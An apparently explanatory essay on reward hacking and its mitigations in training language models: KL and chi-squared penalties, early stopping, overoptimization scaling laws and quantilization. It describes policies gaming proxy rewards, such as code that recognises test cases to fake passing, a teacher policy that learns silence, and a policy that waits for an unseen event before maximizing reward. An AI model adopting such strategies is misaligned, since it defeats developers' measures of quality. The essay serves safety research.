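Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1% because the training data is too limited to rule it out. A policy identical to the imitation model has zero KL divergence from that model but infinite KL divergence from the people, who never take the action. Training the imitation model keeps the people's divergence from the model small, but this doesn't limit a new policy's divergence from the people.

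Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues maximum reward. If the reward and the event are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer.
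3. No evidence so far can distinguish the two programs, because they have made identical predictions. If the second is n bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−n) times the weight of the first.
4. A policy trained on the reward can wait for the event and then behave as the second program predicts, at a cost of at most about n × ln 2 nats.

If n is 20, the KL penalty is about 14 nats, and the policy incurs it only once, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows with the data, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

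No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a policy that started as the same model played the teacher. The teacher earned a reward for each student reply based on how positive it sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Silence also left room for many more replies within the conversation's 256-token limit.

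The teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. The teacher was silent less consistently with a budget of 10 nats than with 20. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who look only at divergence per token may therefore miss a complete change of strategy.

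If the reference policy shows a behaviour in about one in 22,000 conversations, a policy can show it every time with a KL divergence of only 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the reference policy, which was trained to imitate people, shows this behaviour more often than people do.

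The experiment supports part of the paper's argument, because a policy did find a simple, inhuman pattern that its reference policy hadn't ruled out. But the experiment doesn't show that the best strategies for earning reward are generally simple, and the theorem is alarming only if they are. The reward was also a very poor measure of teaching, and the 10-nat results come from three runs, with a fourth excluded because it had learned little.

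One proposal is a more cautious reference policy that considers several plausible models of human behaviour and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Since these probabilities add up to less than one, the system would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, a policy is at least as close to human behaviour as it is to this reference policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference policy efficiently, and it could also prevent a system from finding good strategies that people would never try.

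An employer faces a milder version of this problem. He can learn what salaried staff usually do by watching them for a year, but not what they would do in a situation that has never come up. Training a language model, by contrast, steers it toward the cases where the reference policy is based on the least data.

### Penalties that grow faster

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier an output becomes, so a policy can make a rare exploit much more likely and receive only a small penalty. Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence (χ²). This divergence is half the average of (r − 1)² under the reference policy, where r is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

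KL and chi-squared divergence are similar for changes in common behaviour, but chi-squared divergence is much larger when rare behaviour becomes more likely. The earlier change from 0.5 to 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.37 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.32. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 2.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 125. The policy from the heavy-tail table that gives extreme answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000.

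Under a KL penalty, an output's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. Huang and colleagues show that with their penalty it can grow by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

The running example shows how much this can matter. With a pure chi-squared penalty and pressure a = 1/β, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by

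1 + a × (the output's score − the average score under the reference policy)

as long as this is not negative. The KL penalty multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(a × score). Each row below uses the pressure that gives the highest true value under that penalty.

| Penalty | Best pressure | Probability of good | Probability of exploit | True value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
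| KL | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared | 10.75 | 0.97 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 2.41 |

Under the chi-squared penalty, the exploit's probability grows only about three times as much as the good answer's, so the designer can make good answers almost certain before exploits become a serious problem. Under the KL penalty, he has to stop when only 18% of answers are good. The chi-squared policy does better even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is more than 40 times as large. In this example, limiting how much any rare output's probability could grow was more useful than limiting how far the policy moved.

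The advantage has a simple mathematical source. Suppose the proxy's errors average zero under the reference policy and have a typical size s, their root mean square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their average under a new policy is at most

s × √(2χ²)

so the chi-squared divergence limits how much errors can inflate the policy's score. Huang and colleagues use a bound of this kind to show that an accurate reward model stays fairly accurate for policies with a small chi-squared divergence. KL divergence gives no such limit when errors are heavy-tailed, even if s is finite.

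*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies similar reasoning to rewards in general. It defines a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a designer uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, but the correlation breaks down when a system optimizes speed alone.

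If we split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(2χ²)) / ρ

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The penalty therefore has a natural strength, which falls as the correlation rises. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this rule and builds on it. In the running example ρ is 0.68. Choosing the policy that maximizes the right-hand side guarantees a true value of at least 0.50, and the policy actually achieves 0.76. The designer needs to know the correlation but not what the exploit is.

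The rule's weakness is that the designer has to estimate the correlation from a sample of outputs. If the sample contains no exploits, the proxy and true value agree perfectly in it, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the rule sets the penalty to zero. Training would then end with a policy that produces only exploits.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual penalty on differences between two policies' actions with a penalty on differences in how often the policies reach each state and take each action there. Similar actions can lead to very different results, as when a small change in steering puts a car in a ditch. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, training with their penalty gave a higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions. The chi-squared version of their penalty often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive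 to the choice of coefficient.

Their rule is closer to the economists' reasoning than the ordinary KL penalty is. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and a similar cosine limits the surplus in Baker's model of a misaligned measure. In both cases, a better-aligned measure should be followed more closely. But the reasons differ. A low piece rate saves the cost of worthless effort, while a strong chi-squared penalty guards against errors that the designer hasn't seen.

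A chi-squared penalty would not have stopped the invented details either. An increase from 83% to 97% gives a chi-squared divergence of only 0.07. Any penalty for moving away from the reference policy is weak against faults the reference policy already shows most of the time.

### Rewards from tests

Lambert finds a KL penalty in most RLHF implementations, but practice varies more when a program can check the result, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training on mathematical problems, drops the penalty on the grounds that a policy learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

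The main reason for a penalty is weaker here. A learned reward model may become less accurate just because an answer looks unfamiliar, but a test does not. A reward of 0 or 1 also has no extreme values, so the heavy-tail problem cannot arise.

Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, insecure or hard to change. A developer who drops the KL penalty because the reward is "verifiable" may be mistaking an accurate measure for a complete one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies even when the rewarded task is measured perfectly.

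When the reward is pass-or-fail, all passing answers have the same score, so the exponential tilt keeps the share of readable programs among them the same as in the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to passing answers. For a problem that the reference policy solves one time in ten, the divergence from the reference policy never exceeds 2.3 nats. In theory, a tiny penalty therefore preserves readability among passing programs as well as a large one does, without weakening the incentive to pass. With no penalty, whether passing programs remain as readable depends on the details of training.

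A little evidence suggests that training on tests can leave other qualities unchanged. Wang and colleagues examined published versions of three series of open language models at successive stages of training. Heavy formatting, which earned much of the unbacked reward under their Qwen proxy, became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during training on preferences, then stayed level during the last stage, which used only checkable rewards. But formatting is only one quality, and there is no particular reason for a test to reward it.

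Competition is more likely on problems that are too hard for the reference policy. Suppose the policy solves a problem honestly in one of 1,000 attempts, and in one of 100 writes code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. About 91% of passing programs are then fakes, and the KL penalty preserves that proportion. If a fake is worse than an open failure, even slight optimization pressure lowers true value on this problem, much as a small bonus ruined the builder's work. The economic argument would then imply giving no reward at all, so the developer should write better tests or leave the problem out of training.

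## Early stopping

A developer who stops training early leaves the reward unchanged and uses a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training. Under one idealized kind of training, this produces exactly the same policies as a KL penalty.

### When stopping and penalizing are the same

Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every output y by exp(η·r(y)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After k steps the policy is

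π(y) = π0(y)·exp(kη·r(y)) / Z

This is the exponential tilt with pressure a = kη, so it is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(kη). Training longer has the same effect as lowering β.

With η = 0.01, true value in the running example peaks after about 81 steps, when kη is about 0.8. A developer who sets β to 1.23 and trains to the end gets the same policy as one who uses no penalty and stops at step 81.

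With a fixed number of steps, halving every reward also halves the pressure.

### Why a neural network takes another path

Ordinary training changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest case, each output has one parameter of its own, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The gradient for output y is then

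π(y) × (r(y) − E[r])

The idealized step changes the parameter by η·r(y) regardless of how common the output is, but gradient training changes rare outputs slowly because of the factor π(y).

This makes a large difference in the running example, where good answers start out ninety times as common as exploits. If we follow the exact gradient in small steps, exploits make up about 0.2% of answers when half the answers are good. When 99% are good, exploits are down to about 0.04% and true value is about 0.99, whereas under the exponential tilt true value never gets above 0.13. Exploits still take over eventually, but only after far more training. Stopping early on this path gives a much better policy than any KL penalty could.

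In real training, the model also learns only from the answers it samples. The runs by Wang and colleagues sampled about 307,000 answers each. An exploit that stayed at a probability of one in a million would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing at least once in such a run. The tilt lacks this protection because it favours any output with a high enough score, sampled or not.

But a language model produces all its answers with the same parameters, so an update that favours specific, correct answers may also make specific, invented ones more common. How well early stopping prevents exploits therefore depends on how closely they resemble good answers, which the simple case does not account for.

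### Curves of gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how gold reward changes as optimization continues. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

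They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d × (c₁ − c₂·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (c₁ − c₂·ln d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the proxy and on the method. Larger proxies had a smaller c₂, so gold reward declined later and more gently. Gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks on the first curve, and at about 7.4 times on the second.

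The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted the results well at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They acknowledge that the curve for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

The covariance rule explains why the square root is a natural scale. Under weak pressure a, true value rises by a·Cov(V, r), and the KL divergence is about ½a²·Var(r). Combining the two gives

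gain in true value ≈ ρ × σ × √(2·KL)

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value under the reference policy, and σ is the standard deviation of true value. The first part of the curve thus depends on how well the proxy ranks ordinary answers, and says little about what happens at the extremes. In the idealized training, KL divergence also grows with the square of the number of steps at first, and Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth in their runs without a penalty.

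They also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but policies with the same KL divergence had the same gold reward whatever the penalty. They concluded that the penalty acted much like early stopping and left it out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also kept each policy close to a recent version of itself, so even the runs without a KL penalty constrained the policy somewhat.

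### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments instead of gold reward, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence.

The finding that a KL penalty merely acts like early stopping has less support from later work. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every run used early stopping, based on how often a judge model preferred the policy's answers during training. The table shows how often the judge preferred each final policy's answers to reference answers on test questions.

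| Policy size (parameters) | Early stopping alone | Early stopping and a KL penalty | Early stopping and gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients, which steers training towards policies whose score would change little if their parameters changed slightly. The comparison slightly favours both penalties, since the researchers tuned the strength of each. Even so, the KL penalty's gain of 4 to 9 percentage points suggests that, unlike early stopping, it changed the path of training in these runs as well as its length.

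Many developers now also repeat the whole procedure, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model and training the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add c₂·d·ln k to gold reward, assuming that the constants stay the same and that each round starts where the last one stopped. Going from one round to two would then add 0.69·c₂·d, and going from three to four would add only 0.29·c₂·d.

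Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of their methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. The diminishing gains match the prediction, but the prediction's assumption about starting points does not fit their best method, which restarted from the original policy every round and trained each reward model on all the preferences so far.

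When each round continued from the previous policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's answers had lost so much variety that further training could hardly change them. Stopping too late in one round can therefore spoil later rounds, unless the developer has kept an earlier checkpoint.

### Choosing when to stop

The most direct method is to measure gold reward on fresh prompts at regular checkpoints and keep the checkpoint with the highest reward. The measurements don't need to be very precise. In the running example, a developer would need to judge about 350 answers per checkpoint to distinguish the best policy from the one at a = 1.5, which is worse than no training. Distinguishing the best policy from the one at a = 1 would take tens of thousands of answers, but choosing the wrong one would lower true value by less than 0.01.

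*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests a signal that needs no gold measure. When a small policy learned to get high scores for wrong answers from the model grading its math, the training gradient grew as the policy's true accuracy collapsed. But in other runs the gradient also spiked whenever training restarted from a new reference policy, so a rise doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The paper also warns that the signal could mislead if a wrong answer earns a high score over a broad, flat region.

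**A KL budget.** A developer can instead stop at a fixed KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large this budget should be when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. They assume that the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

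σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the budget in nats and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2·ln N) above the mean. Divergence beyond roughly ln(pM) nats therefore has no further information to use.

If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the recommended budget only from about 6 nats to 13. Over that range, the peak gold reward in the experiments closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, though, ln M itself fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root). The experiments used best-of-n and a simulated tilt, and did not train a policy.

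That matters because a KL budget that suits one method can be useless for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A budget may transfer better within one method, since gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule with a guarantee. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves the policy straight towards higher proxy reward until it hits a face, then along that face in a new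 direction. Each turn makes proxy reward rise more slowly per unit of distance and can make true reward fall.

Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ, and the true reward could fall if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its greatest possible value, or half that value for θ = 30 degrees. No true reward within θ of the proxy can then fall during training, and no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case.

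Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems such as grids and trees. It prevented every fall in true reward, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, true reward fell from its peak in only 19.3% of cases, so training to the end would have done no harm in the rest. Such a rule makes most sense where a fall would be very harmful.

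The guarantee fails if the designer's θ is too small. The angle also doesn't depend on how common an output is, so in the running example the rare exploit counts as much as the ordinary answer, and the angle between proxy and true value is about 152 degrees. At that angle, no amount of training is guaranteed to be safe, although mild optimization pressure helps.

**Stopping without training.** Khalaf and colleagues apply the same idea to methods that select among a fixed policy's answers. Their "hacking threshold" is the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the setting is the number of answers drawn. In the running example, the threshold is n = 29. True value is about 0.77 there and turns negative after n = 182. Best-of-n does better than the tilt because it uses only the order of the scores, so the exploit's score of 3 has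 no more influence than a score of 1.1. A developer can lower n at once if it is too high, but needs an old checkpoint to undo overtraining.

### Does the economic argument justify stopping?

A developer who stops training when the gold reward starts to fall has a measure of quality. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal has no signal for the unmeasured task, so he weakens the reward for the measured one. With such a signal, he could pay for quality directly. The developer could likewise train on the gold score, which gave Wang and colleagues a better policy than training on the proxy did.

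When people do the judging, the better measure often takes too many resources to apply to every answer, but that doesn't explain why the developer should use it only to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues scored 500 answers with their gold models every ten rounds, or 30,000 answers per run. Auditing 5% of the training answers took only about 15,000 gold scores and still improved the policy. In the run where gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600, stopping at the peak would have gained almost nothing because the reward stayed flat afterwards.

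A stronger reply is that the measure is useful only as long as nobody trains on it. If the gold score entered the reward, the policy might learn to exploit that score's flaws too. Wang and colleagues found a hint of a similar problem when they audited only answers that one proxy scored much higher than another did, as slightly more training answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold. Choosing the best of 60 checkpoints puts much less pressure on the measure, because the choice can carry at most ln 60, or about 4.1 nats, of information about the measure's flaws.

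This reply fits Baker's and Holmström's argument about manipulation better than the argument about an unmeasured task. It also depends on a difference between employees and policies. Suppose a school district gives a few classes an independent exam and will end its bonus for test scores if results on that exam fall. Teachers who know this have a reason to prepare pupils for the independent exam as well, so it may gradually become another target. Ordinary training gives a policy no such reason, because the decision to stop never enters the reward. The developer can therefore keep using an independent measure to decide when to stop.

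An employer may also leave a known measure out of a contract because a court could not verify it. That reason doesn't apply to a developer, who can put any number into the reward.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps, or at a fixed KL divergence, is strictly a weak incentive, because the developer limits the optimization pressure in advance and does not look at quality during the run. The developer may still know, from earlier runs, where gold reward usually peaks. This is consistent with the 1991 model, in which the principal knows how the tasks compete and what each is worth but cannot see how much of each the agent does.

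He still can't get the budget from the economic formula, because a policy has no cost of effort to balance against the gains. The only real cost of a longer run is computing time, which can justify stopping even with a perfect reward, once the next step would gain less than it costs. In the run that peaked at step 370, 38% of the steps came after the peak.

A fixed budget also relies on the new run resembling the earlier ones. If a new reward model has a flaw that the old one lacked, gold reward may peak much sooner, and only a developer who is still checking quality will notice.

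## Quantilization

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves overall, but it can let one rare output become hundreds of times as likely. Quantilization limits the increase for each output separately. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program designed to win as much money as possible on the stock market. Such a program might crash the market because its goal does not include avoiding a crash.

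A quantilizer needs a proxy score and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible output. The designer chooses a fraction q, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Rank all outputs by proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring outputs until their base probabilities add up to q. If a group of tied outputs would exceed q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Draw one of the kept outputs at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

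When q is 1, the quantilizer draws from the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer, which always picks the highest-scoring output. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by their probability. For a language model, the natural choice is the reference policy.

### A limit on every output

Write p(y) for the base probability of an output y, and Q(y) for its probability under the quantilizer. An output kept in full has Q(y) = p(y)/q, an output kept in part has less, and a discarded output has zero. So for every output,

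Q(y) ≤ p(y) / q

Now let c(y) be any harm that an output might do, measured by a number that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause. The designer does not have to know what the harm is or which outputs cause it.

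Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher average proxy score. A policy that made some output more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if that output were the only harmful one. This limits the probability of each output, so a policy gets the highest average score by starting with the top-ranked output and giving each one as much probability as its limit allows until none is left, as a quantilizer does.

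### The same distance with less harm

In the running example, the top tenth of the reference policy's answers contains all the exploits (0.001), all the good answers (0.09) and a small part of the ordinary ones (0.009). Dividing by 0.1 gives 1% exploits, 90% good answers and 9% ordinary ones. The true value is 0.9 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.85, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is

0.01 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 10 + 0.09 × ln(0.09 / 0.909) = 1.89 nats.

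The exponential tilt reaches the same divergence at a pressure of about 2.22, with very different results:

| Policy | Good | Ordinary | Exploit | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Exponential tilt | 33% | 36% | 31% | 1.27 | −1.23 |

Exploits become ten times as common under the quantilizer and more than 300 times as common under the tilt. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the reference policy but differ in safety. Like best-of-n, a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores. An answer that the proxy overrates by a million points gains no more than one overrated just enough to reach the top, so heavy-tailed errors don't weaken the guarantee.

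### The price of the guarantee

If the rare high-scoring answer had a true value of 5 instead of −5, the quantilizer would still give it only 1% of the time, for an average true value of 0.95, while a maximizer would achieve 5. A designer who sees only the proxy scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

The quantilizer does better than the maximizer by 5.85 if the rare answer is an exploit, and worse by 4.05 if it is excellent. A designer who thinks the answer has more than a 59% chance of being excellent would therefore do better on average to maximize. The quantilizer's guarantee is a worst-case one, so it suits a designer who has no idea where the harm lies or who cannot accept the worst outcome. A designer with good reasons for assigning probabilities to the possible harms can use those probabilities to find a policy with a higher expected value.

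*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, questions whether quantilizers are worth the loss in performance, arguing that they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. The size of the loss depends on how common good outputs are under the base distribution. In the running example the loss is small, since 9% of the reference policy's answers are already good. But if the reference policy solves a hard problem only once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100, even if the proxy identifies solutions perfectly.

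### Best-of-n sampling

Nobody can rank every answer a language model might give, so a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction to quantilizers, suggests drawing N answers, keeping the k with the highest scores and picking one of those at random. The commenter also calls best-of-n sampling simpler and almost as good.

Both methods limit how much more likely any output can become. An answer with base probability p appears N·p times on average among the N draws, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being the final choice, so the answer's final probability is at most (N/k)·p. If the designer keeps ten answers out of 100, no answer can become more than ten times as likely. Best-of-n is the case where k = 1, so its limit is a factor of n.

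In the running example, best-of-10 gives 60% good answers, 39% ordinary ones and 1% exploits, for a true value of 0.56. The risk of an exploit is about the same as under the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the share of good answers is lower because all ten draws are ordinary 39% of the time. However, best-of-10 needs only ten draws. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1), so only answers at the very top become n times as likely.

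*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error. The general upper bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/n is no better. If a policy makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the policy's average error by √n times the typical error under the base distribution.

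The methods differ more in how extra computation affects them. Drawing more answers raises the optimization pressure of best-of-n, whereas a quantilizer with a fixed q finds the top fraction more precisely. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and then choose the highest-scoring remaining answer. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Best-of-n then picks an unsafe answer 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. If the filter rejects few answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick one about 10% of the time, however many answers the designer draws.

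### Common harms and hidden benefits

The guarantee is most useful against errors that are rare under the base distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows why such errors can matter so much. The paper models the world as a continuous space of states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and assumes that training guarantees close agreement between the proxy and human values on nearly all states. However strict this requirement is, some proxy satisfies it and still leads to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimization. The proof adds a spike to the proxy at the state people value least, making that state the proxy's highest point. The spike is narrow enough that the proxy still meets the requirement.

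Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one way to avoid this. If the spike has a base probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects it at most 1% of the time. They acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

If a flaw has a base probability of q or more, every answer the quantilizer selects can have it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one starting policy invented details in 83% of its answers about things that do not exist. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 built on that policy could invent details in all such answers without violating its guarantee. Wachi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about safety filters. Staying close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter limits how much selection can increase the share of unsafe answers, but it cannot remove the unsafe answers that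 already pass.

The proof also requires that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the unmeasured part of true value can be good as well as bad. Suppose first that it can only be bad, so the proxy never underrates an output, and that the proxy overrates outputs by k on average under the base distribution. Then

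true value ≥ average proxy score under the quantilizer − k/q

In the running example, the proxy overrates only exploits, each by 8, so k is 0.008. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.93 − 0.08 = 0.85, which the quantilizer achieves exactly.

If an output can have an unmeasured benefit of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1/q − 1), which is 9c when q = 0.1. This is because, in the base distribution, benefits from the outputs a quantilizer discards may offset harm from the outputs it keeps. If half of a company's usual decisions raise profits but do 100 points of unmeasured harm, and the other half do 100 points of unmeasured good, the average is zero and the base distribution looks harmless. But a quantilizer that keeps the more profitable half does 100 points of harm every time.

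Carey proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee when unmeasured benefits have an upper limit. When only unmeasured harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the base distribution. When neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

### Choosing q

Lowering q always raises the proxy reward or leaves it unchanged, so the proxy can't reveal when q is too low. In the running example, true value peaks when q is just large enough to include every good answer:

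| Fraction q | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.091 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | 3.00 | −5.00 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting this setting can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The safe range in the table is fairly wide, from about 0.09 to 0.05, but only because good answers are ninety times as common as exploits. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post by Carey, similarly concludes that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and that imitation is usually best otherwise.

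A designer who knew k could choose the q with the highest guarantee, which in the example is 0.091. But he would have to estimate k from a sample of outputs, and a sample without exploits would lead him to make q as small as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open the question of when a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold from experience.

### Many decisions in a row

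If a quantilizer makes T decisions separately, a particular sequence of decisions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose a company's payments need three approvals, and a fraudulent payment has an independent 1% chance of passing each one. It would pass all three once in a million cases. If the company used a quantilizer with q = 0.1 for each approval, the chance of passing each one could rise to 10%, and the fraud could succeed once in a thousand cases.

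The limit of 1/q still holds for total harm if each decision does its own separate harm, but it can fail if harm depends on a combination of decisions. A designer can avoid this problem by ranking complete sequences and quantilizing once. For a language model, the designer would rank whole answers, because choosing each of 400 tokens with q = 0.1 could make an answer up to 10^400 times as likely. But a long project has a vast number of possible sequences, and the designer would have to draw and score complete plans before the first step.

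An agent might also delegate its work to another system that maximizes. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if it is rare under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds new agents, so protection would again depend on how rare such changes are under the base distribution.

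### Experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that did not match the real aim:

- In a task with a car between two hills, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, and the proxy was how far right the car was.
- In a task with a hopping robot, the aim was to keep moving forward without falling, and the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward.
- In a pinball game, the aim was a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the proxy was the score alone.

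People provided between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations of each task by playing it. Carey trained quantilizers, which were neural networks that imitated the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, and compared them with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy. The quantilizers had higher true reward than the maximizing agent in all three tasks. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping task clearly did better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

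This shows that staying near human behaviour helped, but gives little evidence that selecting by the proxy added much. The results also don't match the theory. The guarantee applied only to pinball, because no other task had an upper limit on unmeasured value, yet quantilization worked best in the hopping task. Carey notes that the networks only approximated a quantilizer and learned from a limited sample of demonstrations.

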